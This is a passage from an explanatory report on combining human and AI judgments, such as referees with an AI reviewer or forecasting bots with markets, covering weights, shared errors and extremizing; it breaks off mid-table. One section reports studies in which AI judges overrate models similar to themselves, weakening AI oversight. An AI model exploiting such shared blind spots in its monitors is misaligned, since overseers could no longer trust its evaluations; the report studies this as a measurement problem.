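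*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully. Both combinations use the same underlying forecasts, whose variability can hide the effect of the weights. So a study that finds no significant difference between fitted and equal weights may have had too few cases to detect one.

The accuracy of an equal-weights rule also depends on who is included. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A team of the top ten bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind. A short track record may be enough to identify the clearly weak assessors even when it can't rank the strong ones. An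 editor could use it to drop the weak assessors and weight the rest equally.

### Shrinking the weights

A compromise is to move each estimated accuracy part of the way towards the average, which is called shrinkage. One simple version adds m imaginary cases to every record, judged at the average accuracy ā:

a′ = (n·a + m·ā)/(n + m)

With no real cases, everyone has the same accuracy and the weights are equal. As the record grows, the imaginary cases matter less.

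Suppose the AI reviewer was right on 92 of 100 papers and each of two referees on 75 of 100. On the raw records, the AI reviewer's odds are 11.5 against the referees' combined 9, so it would outvote them. Adding 50 cases to each record at the average accuracy of 80.7% lowers the AI reviewer to 88.2% and raises the referees to 76.9%. The odds become 7.5 against 11.1, so the referees win. If each assessor had the same percentages over 1,000 papers, the 50 extra cases would hardly matter, and the AI reviewer would still win by 10.7 to 9.3.

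The right value of m depends on how much assessors' true accuracies vary. It is roughly ā(1−ā)/τ² − 1, where ā is the average accuracy and τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies. With an average of 80%, m is about 50 if true accuracies typically lie five or six points from the average, and 15 if they typically lie ten points from it. m is smaller when accuracies vary more because a large observed difference between assessors is then more likely to be real.

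The average should also come from similar assessors where possible. An editor can learn very little from one referee's record of five checked papers, but the combined record of all the journal's referees may be long enough to be useful. For an AI reviewer, the closest comparison is usually an earlier version of the same system.

### When a new version arrives

A new model version may be much better than the old one, or worse on some kinds of cases. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists sudden changes in the process behind the data as one reason estimated weights perform erratically. Replacing a model is such a change, and with current AI systems it can happen several times a year.

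The Metaculus contests show how quickly a track record can go out of date. In the second quarter of 2025, the top bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question. The gap fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, which is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). An editor who set weights using the 2025 results would have given the bots much too little influence a year later.

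ForecastBench, an ongoing test of language models' forecasts of real events, shows a similar change. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, still had a modest lead over the best models. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

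Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that comparison in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest, but its main objection is reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

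AI systems may also add little on questions that already have a market price. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that, after correction for the number of tests, none had beaten the market price it was given. The superforecasters' median didn't beat the market price either.

The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity because the professionals were forecasting at the same time as the bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August; de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but it leaves open how well they do on other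 kinds, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election. For ordinary questions about public events, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters now seem about level, so equal weights are a sensible starting point.

An editor can still give the old version's record some weight. If past updates have typically moved the AI reviewer's accuracy by about five points, an old record of 85% counts as about 50 cases for the new version, even if it contains thousands. The editor can use those 50 as the imaginary cases in the shrinkage formula until the new version has its own record.

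The editor could also run the new version on old papers whose replication results are known. This is quick, but the model may have seen the results in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns of this problem and of a related one, in which a model's search tools find information from after the forecast date. A fair test would use only papers whose replications came out after the model's training data ended, and would keep those results out of the model's searches.

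### Combining an AI forecast with market prices

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested fitted weights on real forecasts. In their system, ten AI agents search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervising agent then looks up facts they disagree on, and a final step corrects the system's tendency to stay too close to 50%. The researchers combined the system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. These prices stand in for human judgment, although some traders may use AI.

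The researchers used two sets of questions. The harder set came from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each, 1,610 in all. The easier set had 76 market questions from ForecastBench. For each set, they used regression to find the two weights, adding up to one, that gave the lowest Brier score. To test the combination fairly, they scored each question with weights fitted to the others.

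| Question set | Measure | AI forecast | Market price | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | Brier score | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| | Weight (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.67 (0.53–0.80) | |
| ForecastBench markets | Brier score | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| | Weight (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) | 0.14 (0.00–0.58) | |

On the harder questions, the AI was less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts gave better results than the market alone. On the easier questions, the AI was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price made its forecasts slightly worse.

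A short formula helps to explain the difference. If two forecasts have Brier scores B₁ and B₂, and the first has weight w, the Brier score of the mix is

w·B₁ + (1−w)·B₂ − w(1−w)·D

where D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. The first two terms are the average of the two scores, and the last is the benefit from disagreement. The less accurate forecaster deserves some weight only if D is larger than the gap between the Brier scores.

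On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy was 0.015. The reported figures imply that D was about 0.045, which means that the AI and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points. This disagreement was large relative to the gap in accuracy. The formula shows that equal weights would have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted weights and still better than the market alone.

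On the easier questions, the gap was 0.022 and D was only about 0.03. Even the best weights, chosen with hindsight, would have lowered the AI's Brier score by less than 0.001. With just 76 questions, errors in the weights easily raise the score by more than that, as the wide intervals suggest.

The AI had also seen the market price before forecasting on these questions, so the price could add little to its forecast. Without the price, its Brier score was worse (0.085 instead of 0.075). Averaging the forecast with the price therefore counts the market's opinion twice, just as an editor would count the referees' opinions twice if the AI reviewer had read their reports first.

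The researchers also compared ways of combining the ten agents' forecasts, this time on 498 ForecastBench questions. A simple average scored 0.1140, against 0.1182 for a single forecast chosen at random, and the median scored almost the same as the average. A language model that read all ten forecasts and picked the one it judged best scored 0.1191, no better than choosing at random. The researchers found that language models asked to weigh up the forecasts tended to give outlying opinions too much weight. The supervising agent beat the simple average, scoring 0.1125, by searching for further evidence and changing the average only when it was highly confident.

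### Weighting by confidence in each case

A track record gives an assessor the same weight on every paper, although most assessors find some papers easier than others. Suppose an AI reviewer is right 85% of the time overall but gives one paper only a 0.60 probability of replicating, while a referee gives it a 0.80 probability of failing. If both probabilities are calibrated, the AI reviewer's odds are 1.5 to 1 for replication and the referee's are 4 to 1 against. The editor should side with the referee on this paper, even though the AI reviewer has the better record. When assessors report their confidence, a pair can therefore be more accurate than its stronger member, which isn't possible if the two give only verdicts without probabilities.

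*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea with logistic regression. Each assessor's answer is coded as a number whose sign shows the option chosen and whose size shows the assessor's confidence. Fitting the regression to past cases gives a weight for each assessor's confidence. If every confidence were set to 1 and the errors were independent, the fitted coefficients would estimate the log-odds weights above.

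The method was tested on predictions of neuroscience results. Participants saw two versions of a published abstract, one real and one with altered findings, and had to pick the real one. The 171 human experts gave 503 usable answers on 100 abstracts. They were paired with three Llama 2 models, each of which chose the version whose text was more predictable to it. The size of the difference in predictability between the two versions served as the model's confidence.

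The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers ignored confidence and used only the answers, adding a human no longer reliably improved the teams (p = 0.36). The teams shared the same models and human answers, so their results are not independent. The researchers deliberately avoided the strongest models because a human can add little to a far superior model.

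In a second test, people and image-recognition programs identified objects in heavily distorted pictures. Adding a human again improved every team, but this time ignoring confidence did no harm, and teams of machines did better without it. Confidence is useful only if it predicts accuracy on the individual case. The Scale Labs results on predicting experiments suggest that language models' confidence may not, so an editor should check an AI reviewer's confidence against outcomes before using it as a weight.

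### A tournament that no human-AI pair won

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found no benefit from combining humans and AI. Humans and AI models predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each AI model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The humans and models all used the same anonymous summaries, and none could look up the results because the fundraising hadn't finished.

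The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the money the projects raised. The best investor reached 0.45, and the managers as a group reached 0.19. Combining the model's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67, and no other human-AI pair beat the model alone. Four ways of merging the rankings gave similar results, but none of them weighted the assessors by accuracy.

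Equal weights were a poor choice for assessors this far apart, but even the best weights would hardly have improved on the model's ranking alone. The correlations with the outcome were 0.74 for the model, 0.45 for the investor and 0.67 for their equally weighted average, which implies that the two rankings correlated with each other at about 0.58. Adding a weaker assessor's ranking to a stronger one's helps only if the weaker one's correlation with the outcome is higher than the stronger one's multiplied by the correlation between the two. That threshold was 0.74 × 0.58 = 0.43, which the investor's 0.45 barely exceeded. The best weight for the investor would have been about 4%, with a gain too small to notice. These figures are rough because there were only 30 projects, but they suggest that most of what the investor got right was already in the model's ranking.

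That is the main difference from the successful combinations. The market and the AIA Forecaster were similarly accurate, but their forecasts often differed widely. In the neuroscience test, the experts were less accurate than the models, but they found different abstracts difficult, and their confidence showed when to rely on their judgments. The investor was much less accurate than the best model, saw the same summary, and gave a ranking without indicating which parts were most certain.

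The tournament's standard was also demanding, because the researchers picked the best model after the results were in. The 19 models they compared in a separate analysis had an average correlation of 0.51, and an investor choosing among them in advance might well have picked a weaker one. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, the models' results on the two sets of projects correlated at only about 0.54. Results on the first 30 projects were therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which models would do well next time.

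The tournament also shows that an assessor's track record depends on what is measured. The managers' overall ranking was poor, but the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Someone ranking all the projects should therefore give the investor more weight than the managers, but someone choosing five to fund should give the managers more weight.

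## Shared errors between human and AI assessments

A referee and an AI reviewer read the same manuscript, and the AI has learned partly from the literature the referee knows, so one misleading table may fool them both. The weights in the last section don't account for this, because they are based on the assumption that assessors' errors are independent. Error correlation is the degree to which two assessors make errors on the same cases. It is 0 when their errors are independent, and the closer it is to 1, the less a second opinion adds.

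### Agreement and shared error

Two assessors can agree often without sharing errors, because they agree whenever both are right. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they agree on a share ab + (1−a)(1−b) of yes-or-no cases. For two assessors who are each right 95% of the time, this is 90.5%, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out in a comparison of people and vision models. Raw agreement therefore mostly reflects accuracy. A measure known as error consistency corrects for this:

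κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

A referee who is right 75% of the time and an AI reviewer that is right 85% of the time would agree on 67.5% of papers if their errors were independent. If they instead agree on 80%, κ is 0.125/0.325 = 0.38, and the ordinary correlation between their errors is 0.40. They are then both wrong on the same 10% of papers, compared with 3.75% under independence.

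*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines rules that keep the shared verdict whenever the human and the AI agree. Such a rule fails on every paper that both get wrong. Here that is 10% of papers, so the rule can't be right more than 90% of the time, however well the editor settles the disagreements.

Measuring shared error requires an answer key. When two assessments contradict each other, the decision-maker knows that at least one is wrong, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that consistent shared errors produce no contradiction. The answer key can also be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge when measured against human ratings, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal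 reading or disagreement among the human raters.

### How many votes a group of AIs is worth

An editor can run three AI reviewers almost as easily as one, but three similar models are worth less than three independent ones. Suppose n assessors have the same error variance σ² and every pair has error correlation ρ. The error variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. Averaging m independent assessors would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

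m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, three AI votes count as 1.5 independent votes, and ten count as 1.8. However many AI votes there are, they never count as more than 2, because m approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

Actual groups of models are not much better than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges and found that all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions.

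| Source | Assessors | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Spiro's correlation is high partly because a forecast's error includes the luck of the outcome. Two people who both give a fair coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads are always off by 0.5 in the same direction. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has misjudged the coin. Adding forecasters can't remove this part of the error, but the correlation it produces doesn't show that the models misjudge the same things.

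In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. This correlation alone doesn't show that the models shared errors, because models that were all nearly right would also make similar forecasts. But the similarity explains why averaging the seven forecasts brought only a small gain.

The effective number of votes describes averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose three AI reviewers are each right 85% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. Their majority could be right on between 79% and 91% of papers, compared with 94% if their errors were independent. The majority is least accurate when the errors come mostly in pairs, because the two wrong reviewers outvote the one that is right. In that case the editor would do better with a single AI reviewer.

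Humans share errors too, and this can reverse the decision in the running example. If the two referees err independently, their joint verdict has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, which outweighs the AI reviewer's 5.67 to 1. If their error correlation is r, both are right on 0.5625 + 0.1875r of papers and both are wrong on 0.0625 + 0.1875r. At r = 0.3, the odds for their joint verdict fall to 5.2 to 1, so the AI reviewer's vote should win. The decision changes at about r = 0.24, provided that the AI's errors are independent of the referees'. Spiro cites research that found error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so a realistic amount of shared error could reverse the decision.

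### Weights for two correlated estimates

For numerical estimates, the editor can include the correlation in the weights. Let σ_H and σ_A be the typical errors of the human and the AI, with any offsets already removed. If the AI's estimate has weight w, the error variance of the combination is

w²σ_A² + (1−w)²σ_H² + 2w(1−w)ρσ_Hσ_A

The last term is the cost of shared error. The weight that makes the total smallest is

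w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A)/(σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

Suppose the human is typically off by 2 and the AI by 1.

| Error correlation | AI's weight | Human's weight | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.74 |

The first row matches the earlier example with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the human assessment receives zero weight. In general, the less accurate assessor's weight reaches zero when the correlation ρ equals the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

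Beyond that point the human's weight is negative. At a correlation of 0.75, when the AI is too high by 1, the human is too high by 1.5 on average. A human estimate above the AI's is then a sign that the AI's estimate is too high, so the formula puts the combined estimate below the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 10 and the human's is 14, the combined estimate is 1.25 × 10 − 0.25 × 14 = 9, which is lower than both.

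No editor should rely on a negative weight for the human's assessment. The correlation between human and AI errors is estimated from a limited number of checked cases, and small errors in the estimate can change the sign of the weight. If the measured correlation is 0.5 on 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.70, and the human's weight could be anything from 0.14 to −0.18. The possible loss is also larger than the possible gain. An editor who gives the human a weight of −0.25 will typically be off by 0.94 if the true correlation is 0.75, which is slightly better than using the AI alone. If the true correlation is 0.25, the typical error will be 1.22, which is worse than using the AI alone.

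There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a negative weight. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the human and the AI each average a set of equally informative clues, and the sets may overlap. The AI's error variance in the example is a quarter of the human's, so the AI has four times as many clues. The correlation between their errors is then at most 0.5, which it reaches when the AI has every clue the human has. A higher measured value must come from sampling error or from something outside the model, such as a human who exaggerates the AI's mistakes. That habit may disappear with the next referee or the next version of the AI, so it is sensible to replace a negative weight with zero.

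### Why a human and a model can beat two models

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. They then estimated the correlation between the underlying confidence scores of each pair of assessors, after accounting for the right answer. The correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. Some pictures that nearly every program got wrong were easy for people, and vice versa.

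In Steyvers and colleagues' model, an assessor's signal strength is the size of its response to the correct answer relative to its noise. Combining two equally strong assessors multiplies that strength by √(2/(1+ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. To predict where mixed pairs would win, the researchers used correlations of 0.33 for a human and a program, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two programs. With those values, adding an equally strong human raises a program's signal strength by 23%, while adding an equally strong program raises it by 8%.

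The human can therefore be somewhat weaker than the program and still be a better partner for it than a second program. Under the same formulas, a mixed pair beats two programs if the human's signal is at least about 72% as strong as the program's. If human and program errors were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough. The study's 320 comparisons showed a similar pattern, with mixed pairs winning only within a fairly narrow range of relative accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, a weak program, didn't always beat pairing two people. These comparisons tested whether a mixed pair beats both two people and two programs, not whether it beats the better individual.

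The difference persists in newer models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images that could serve as legal evidence. Across 999 images, correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but at 0.26 to 0.34 between the humans and any one model. An editor who already has one AI's opinion on an image may gain more from asking a person than from asking a second AI.

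### When the AI's quality is uncertain

All these weights depend on the editor knowing how accurate the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what happens when the editor doesn't know this, for example because the AI is new. In the paper's model, the decision-maker knows how reliable their own forecasts are and can easily compare them with the AI's, but doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They want a rule that improves on their own judgment at every level of AI quality they consider possible.

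If the decision-maker knew the AI's quality, any useful information the AI added would help. Without that knowledge, they are still guaranteed a gain if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with their own. The decision-maker can then identify the part of the AI's forecast that their own forecast doesn't predict, and move a small step in that direction. If the errors are positively correlated, the best weight on that part might be negative, so the decision-maker may not know which way to move.

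A guaranteed gain is still possible with positively correlated errors, but only if

γ < δ(1 − R²)

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two assessors' errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that the human can predict. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.1 when the human predicts 80% of the variation, but can be as high as 0.3 when the human predicts only 40%. A guaranteed gain therefore requires a human who predicts poorly and an AI that predicts well. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, Byun and Wilder's rule outperformed the human alone only when the human's signal was noisier than the AI's.

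Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors of people and GPT-5 models in two sets of forecasts. One set came from ForecastBench, and the other contained predictions of effect sizes in 43 survey experiments known as the TESS studies. They found a positive correlation in both sets. They also tried prompts that asked the model to correct likely human errors, to reason against the usual view, or to use different information.

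| Forecasts | Prompt | Error correlation with humans | AI's mean squared error | Adjusted human forecast alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Standard | 0.96 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| | Correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| | Contrarian | 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS | Standard | 0.22 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| | Correct human errors | 0.18 | 0.0230 | 0.00524 | 0.00520 |
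| | Contrarian | −0.34 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

The last two columns also show mean squared errors. Byun and Wilder tried 12 combinations of prompt and task, and the correlation was negative only for the contrarian prompt on the TESS studies. That prompt made the AI's own forecasts less accurate but the combined forecast more accurate, with an error 6.5% below the human's instead of 2.7%. With only 43 experiments, that difference may be due to chance.

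The ForecastBench correlation of 0.96 is harder to interpret. The unadjusted forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the AI, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Other studies of ForecastBench report much lower errors for both. Much of the correlation may therefore come from something besides ordinary misjudgment, perhaps from how the study matched forecasts to outcomes. The TESS correlation of 0.22 is more believable, but it still fails the condition of no positive correlation.

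### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a referee and an AI reviewer each put the chance of replication at 0.75 because of the same table. An editor who adds their log odds gets 0.90, but the answer should still be 0.75. Treating related opinions as independent is called correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in many settings.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a human who knows how reliable each source is but ignores the overlap between them. AI advice always helps if the human already has less than half of the AI's information, but advice from a weak AI does more harm than good if the human already has more than half.

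Suppose the human's own information reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. The AI is 30% as precise as the human, and the human already knows two-thirds of what the AI knows. Used correctly, the AI's advice would lower the error to 0.491, but a human who ignores the overlap would raise it to 0.510. For the advice to help that human, the AI would have to be at least two-thirds as precise as the human. If the overlap exceeds three-quarters, a human who ignores it never does better than the more accurate of the two alone.

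The same mistake can occur in formulas. One standard method assumes that human and AI errors are independent and multiplies the AI's odds by a factor based on the human's track record. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the result becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the AI approaches the best possible predictor. Such an AI's probability already reflects any evidence that both can see, so the formula counts that evidence again when it adds the human's assessment. An editor with enough past cases can reduce the problem by fitting one regression to both assessments, because the regression gives less weight to information that they share.

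When a human and an AI make different errors, combining their assessments can make up for some misuse of advice. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that human-AI pairs could outperform both the doctor and the AI alone even when doctors followed the AI too readily, provided that the doctors' and the AI's errors overlapped little enough.

### Choosing weaker but different models

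An editor adding a second AI reviewer may do better with a less accurate model if its errors are less correlated with the first model's. Suppose the first model is typically off by 1. Adding an equally accurate model with an error correlation of 0.8 lowers the typical error of the combined assessment to 0.95. Adding a weaker model that is typically off by 1.2, with a correlation of 0.3, lowers it to 0.87 with the best weights.

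Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this pattern on 113 Metaculus questions. They tried all 101 allowed ways of drawing five forecasts per question from five models. The best mix took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but replacing it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Replacing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, so the reported gains are probably too high.

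In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models could replace a stronger one. They divided 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench into 16 overlapping comparisons and used separate data to learn how to weight the forecasts. In 11 of the 16, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. But each comparison had about 70 pairs, so picking a good one in advance is harder than showing that one exists. Adding more models to a pair didn't consistently help.

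Changing the model reduces shared errors more than changing the prompt does. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. An editor with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on another developer's model rather than on more runs of the same one.

### When a human assessment was written with AI

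Some referees now write their reports with a chatbot, so a seemingly human assessment may also come largely from AI. Suppose a referee copies the verdict of the editor's own AI reviewer on a random half of papers and judges the rest independently. If this raises the referee's accuracy from 75% to 80%, an editor who looked only at track records would increase the weight of the referee's vote from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1.

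The value of the referee's vote now depends on whether it agrees with the AI. The referee agrees with the AI 87.5% of the time when it is right and 62.5% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by only 0.875/0.625 = 1.4. The referee can disagree with the AI only on papers they judged independently, so disagreement still multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 3. An editor who suspects that referees are using AI should discount their agreement with it much more than their disagreement.

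If both referees in the running example had copied their verdicts from a different chatbot that is also right 85% of the time, the editor would be weighing one AI's opinion against another's, and the chance of replication would be 50%.

It is unclear how far AI advice has already made human judgments more alike. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but after adjusting for both moving towards the truth, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is also weak evidence about referees in 2026, because it followed skilled forecasters and took its second measurement in early 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

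### AI judges and the models they judge

Shared errors are also a problem when one AI checks another's work. Suppose an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 85% of the time and marks another system's answer as right whenever it matches its own. The other system is right 75% of the time, and both are wrong on 10% of questions. The judge then accepts the other system's answers on the 70% of questions where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong, so the system appears to be 80% accurate. A perfect system would score only 85%, because the judge would reject its correct answer whenever the judge was wrong.

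*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated those that were more accurate.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI judge's similarity to a model affects the scores it gives that model, even when the two come from different families. Nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers to thousands of exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Their similarity measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models gave to each option.

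All nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another model family therefore reduces this bias only if that judge also makes different mistakes from the model it is judging.

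Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used older models and did not establish the cause, although harder questions explained little of the trend. AI and human forecasts may also be converging. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which more accurate language models made forecasts that correlated more strongly with the combined forecasts of humans. An editor who replaces an AI reviewer with a better one should therefore measure both the new one's accuracy and how strongly its errors correlate with the referees' errors.

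## Extremizing a combined probability

Suppose a referee and an AI reviewer each put a paper's chance of replicating at 0.70, each for reasons the other lacks. Any weighted average of the two is 0.70, but someone who knew both sets of reasons would be more confident than either assessor. Extremizing accounts for this by moving the combined probability further from 0.5. How far to move it depends on how much evidence the assessors share and how cautious each was to begin with.

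### Why an average is too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the excess caution to noise and private information.

Noise can pull an average of probabilities toward 0.5 because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.95, and two assessors err by 2 in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, so that one says 0.72 and the other 0.993. Their average is 0.86, because the low estimate is much further from 0.95 than the high one. Averaging the log odds instead gives 0.95. The median of a large group also avoids this, as long as errors are equally likely in both directions.

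Private information is harder to correct for because it affects the median and the mean log odds too. A forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence knows that the rest might point the other way, so they give a probability closer to 0.5. A forecaster who does this can be perfectly calibrated. But if the members of a group have seen different parts of the evidence, the group knows more than any member, while the average forecast is only as confident as a typical member. In Baron and colleagues' model, missing information makes each forecaster multiply their log odds by some fraction c, and multiplying the combined log odds by 1/c reverses the effect.

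They looked for the best multiplier on 80 two-option questions about international events, using forecasts from a tournament with about 2,000 participants. For each question, they split the forecasters into two groups by self-rated expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Combined by | Best multiplier | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
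| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The mean needs a larger multiplier than the median because noise distorts only the mean. The experts need a smaller multiplier than the others, presumably because they feel they are missing less. Baron and colleagues chose the multipliers on the same questions they used for scoring, so the gains are probably a little too high. The multipliers also come from large crowds, whereas a referee and an AI reviewer have far less private information to pool.

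### The formula

If n assessors give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the extremized probability p̂ is given by

logit(p̂) = d × [logit(p₁) + … + logit(pₙ)]/n

With d = 1, this is the mean of the log odds. With d = n, it is their sum, which is correct when the base rate is 50% and calibrated assessors have independent evidence. Values of d between 1 and n allow for some shared evidence. In the running example, each referee's vote against replication corresponds to a 25% probability of replication, and the AI reviewer's vote for it corresponds to 85%. Averaging the log odds gives 46%, while the editor summed them to get the 39% calculated earlier.

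The formula is a case of Platt scaling, a standard correction for the outputs of machine-learning models, as Alur and colleagues show in their report on the AIA Forecaster. Platt scaling uses the line logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p), which appeared earlier as a way to remove an offset. The formula multiplies the mean of the log odds by d, which is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the odds to the power d. Platt scaling of the pooled odds gives an identical result when a = 0 and b = d. An editor with enough past cases can therefore estimate d by ordinary logistic regression.

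The formula also assumes that the assessors started from 0.5. If a share π of comparable papers replicates, the editor should measure the evidence from π:

logit(p̂) = logit(π) + d × [mean log odds − logit(π)]

Satopää and Ungar (2015) define extremizing as a move away from the average outcome. This is usually, but not always, a move towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer. Suppose 90% of comparable papers replicate and both assessors give this paper a 0.70 probability of replicating. Each has then found evidence against replication. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability should be about 0.38, and moving their average of 0.70 towards 1 would be a serious mistake.

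### Three worked cases

The table applies the formula to three pairs of assessments. The values d = 1.29 and d = √3 (about 1.73) come from a theoretical result discussed below, and setting d = 2 treats the evidence as fully independent.

| Human and AI assessments | Base rate | Mean log odds (d = 1) | d = 1.29 | d = √3 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
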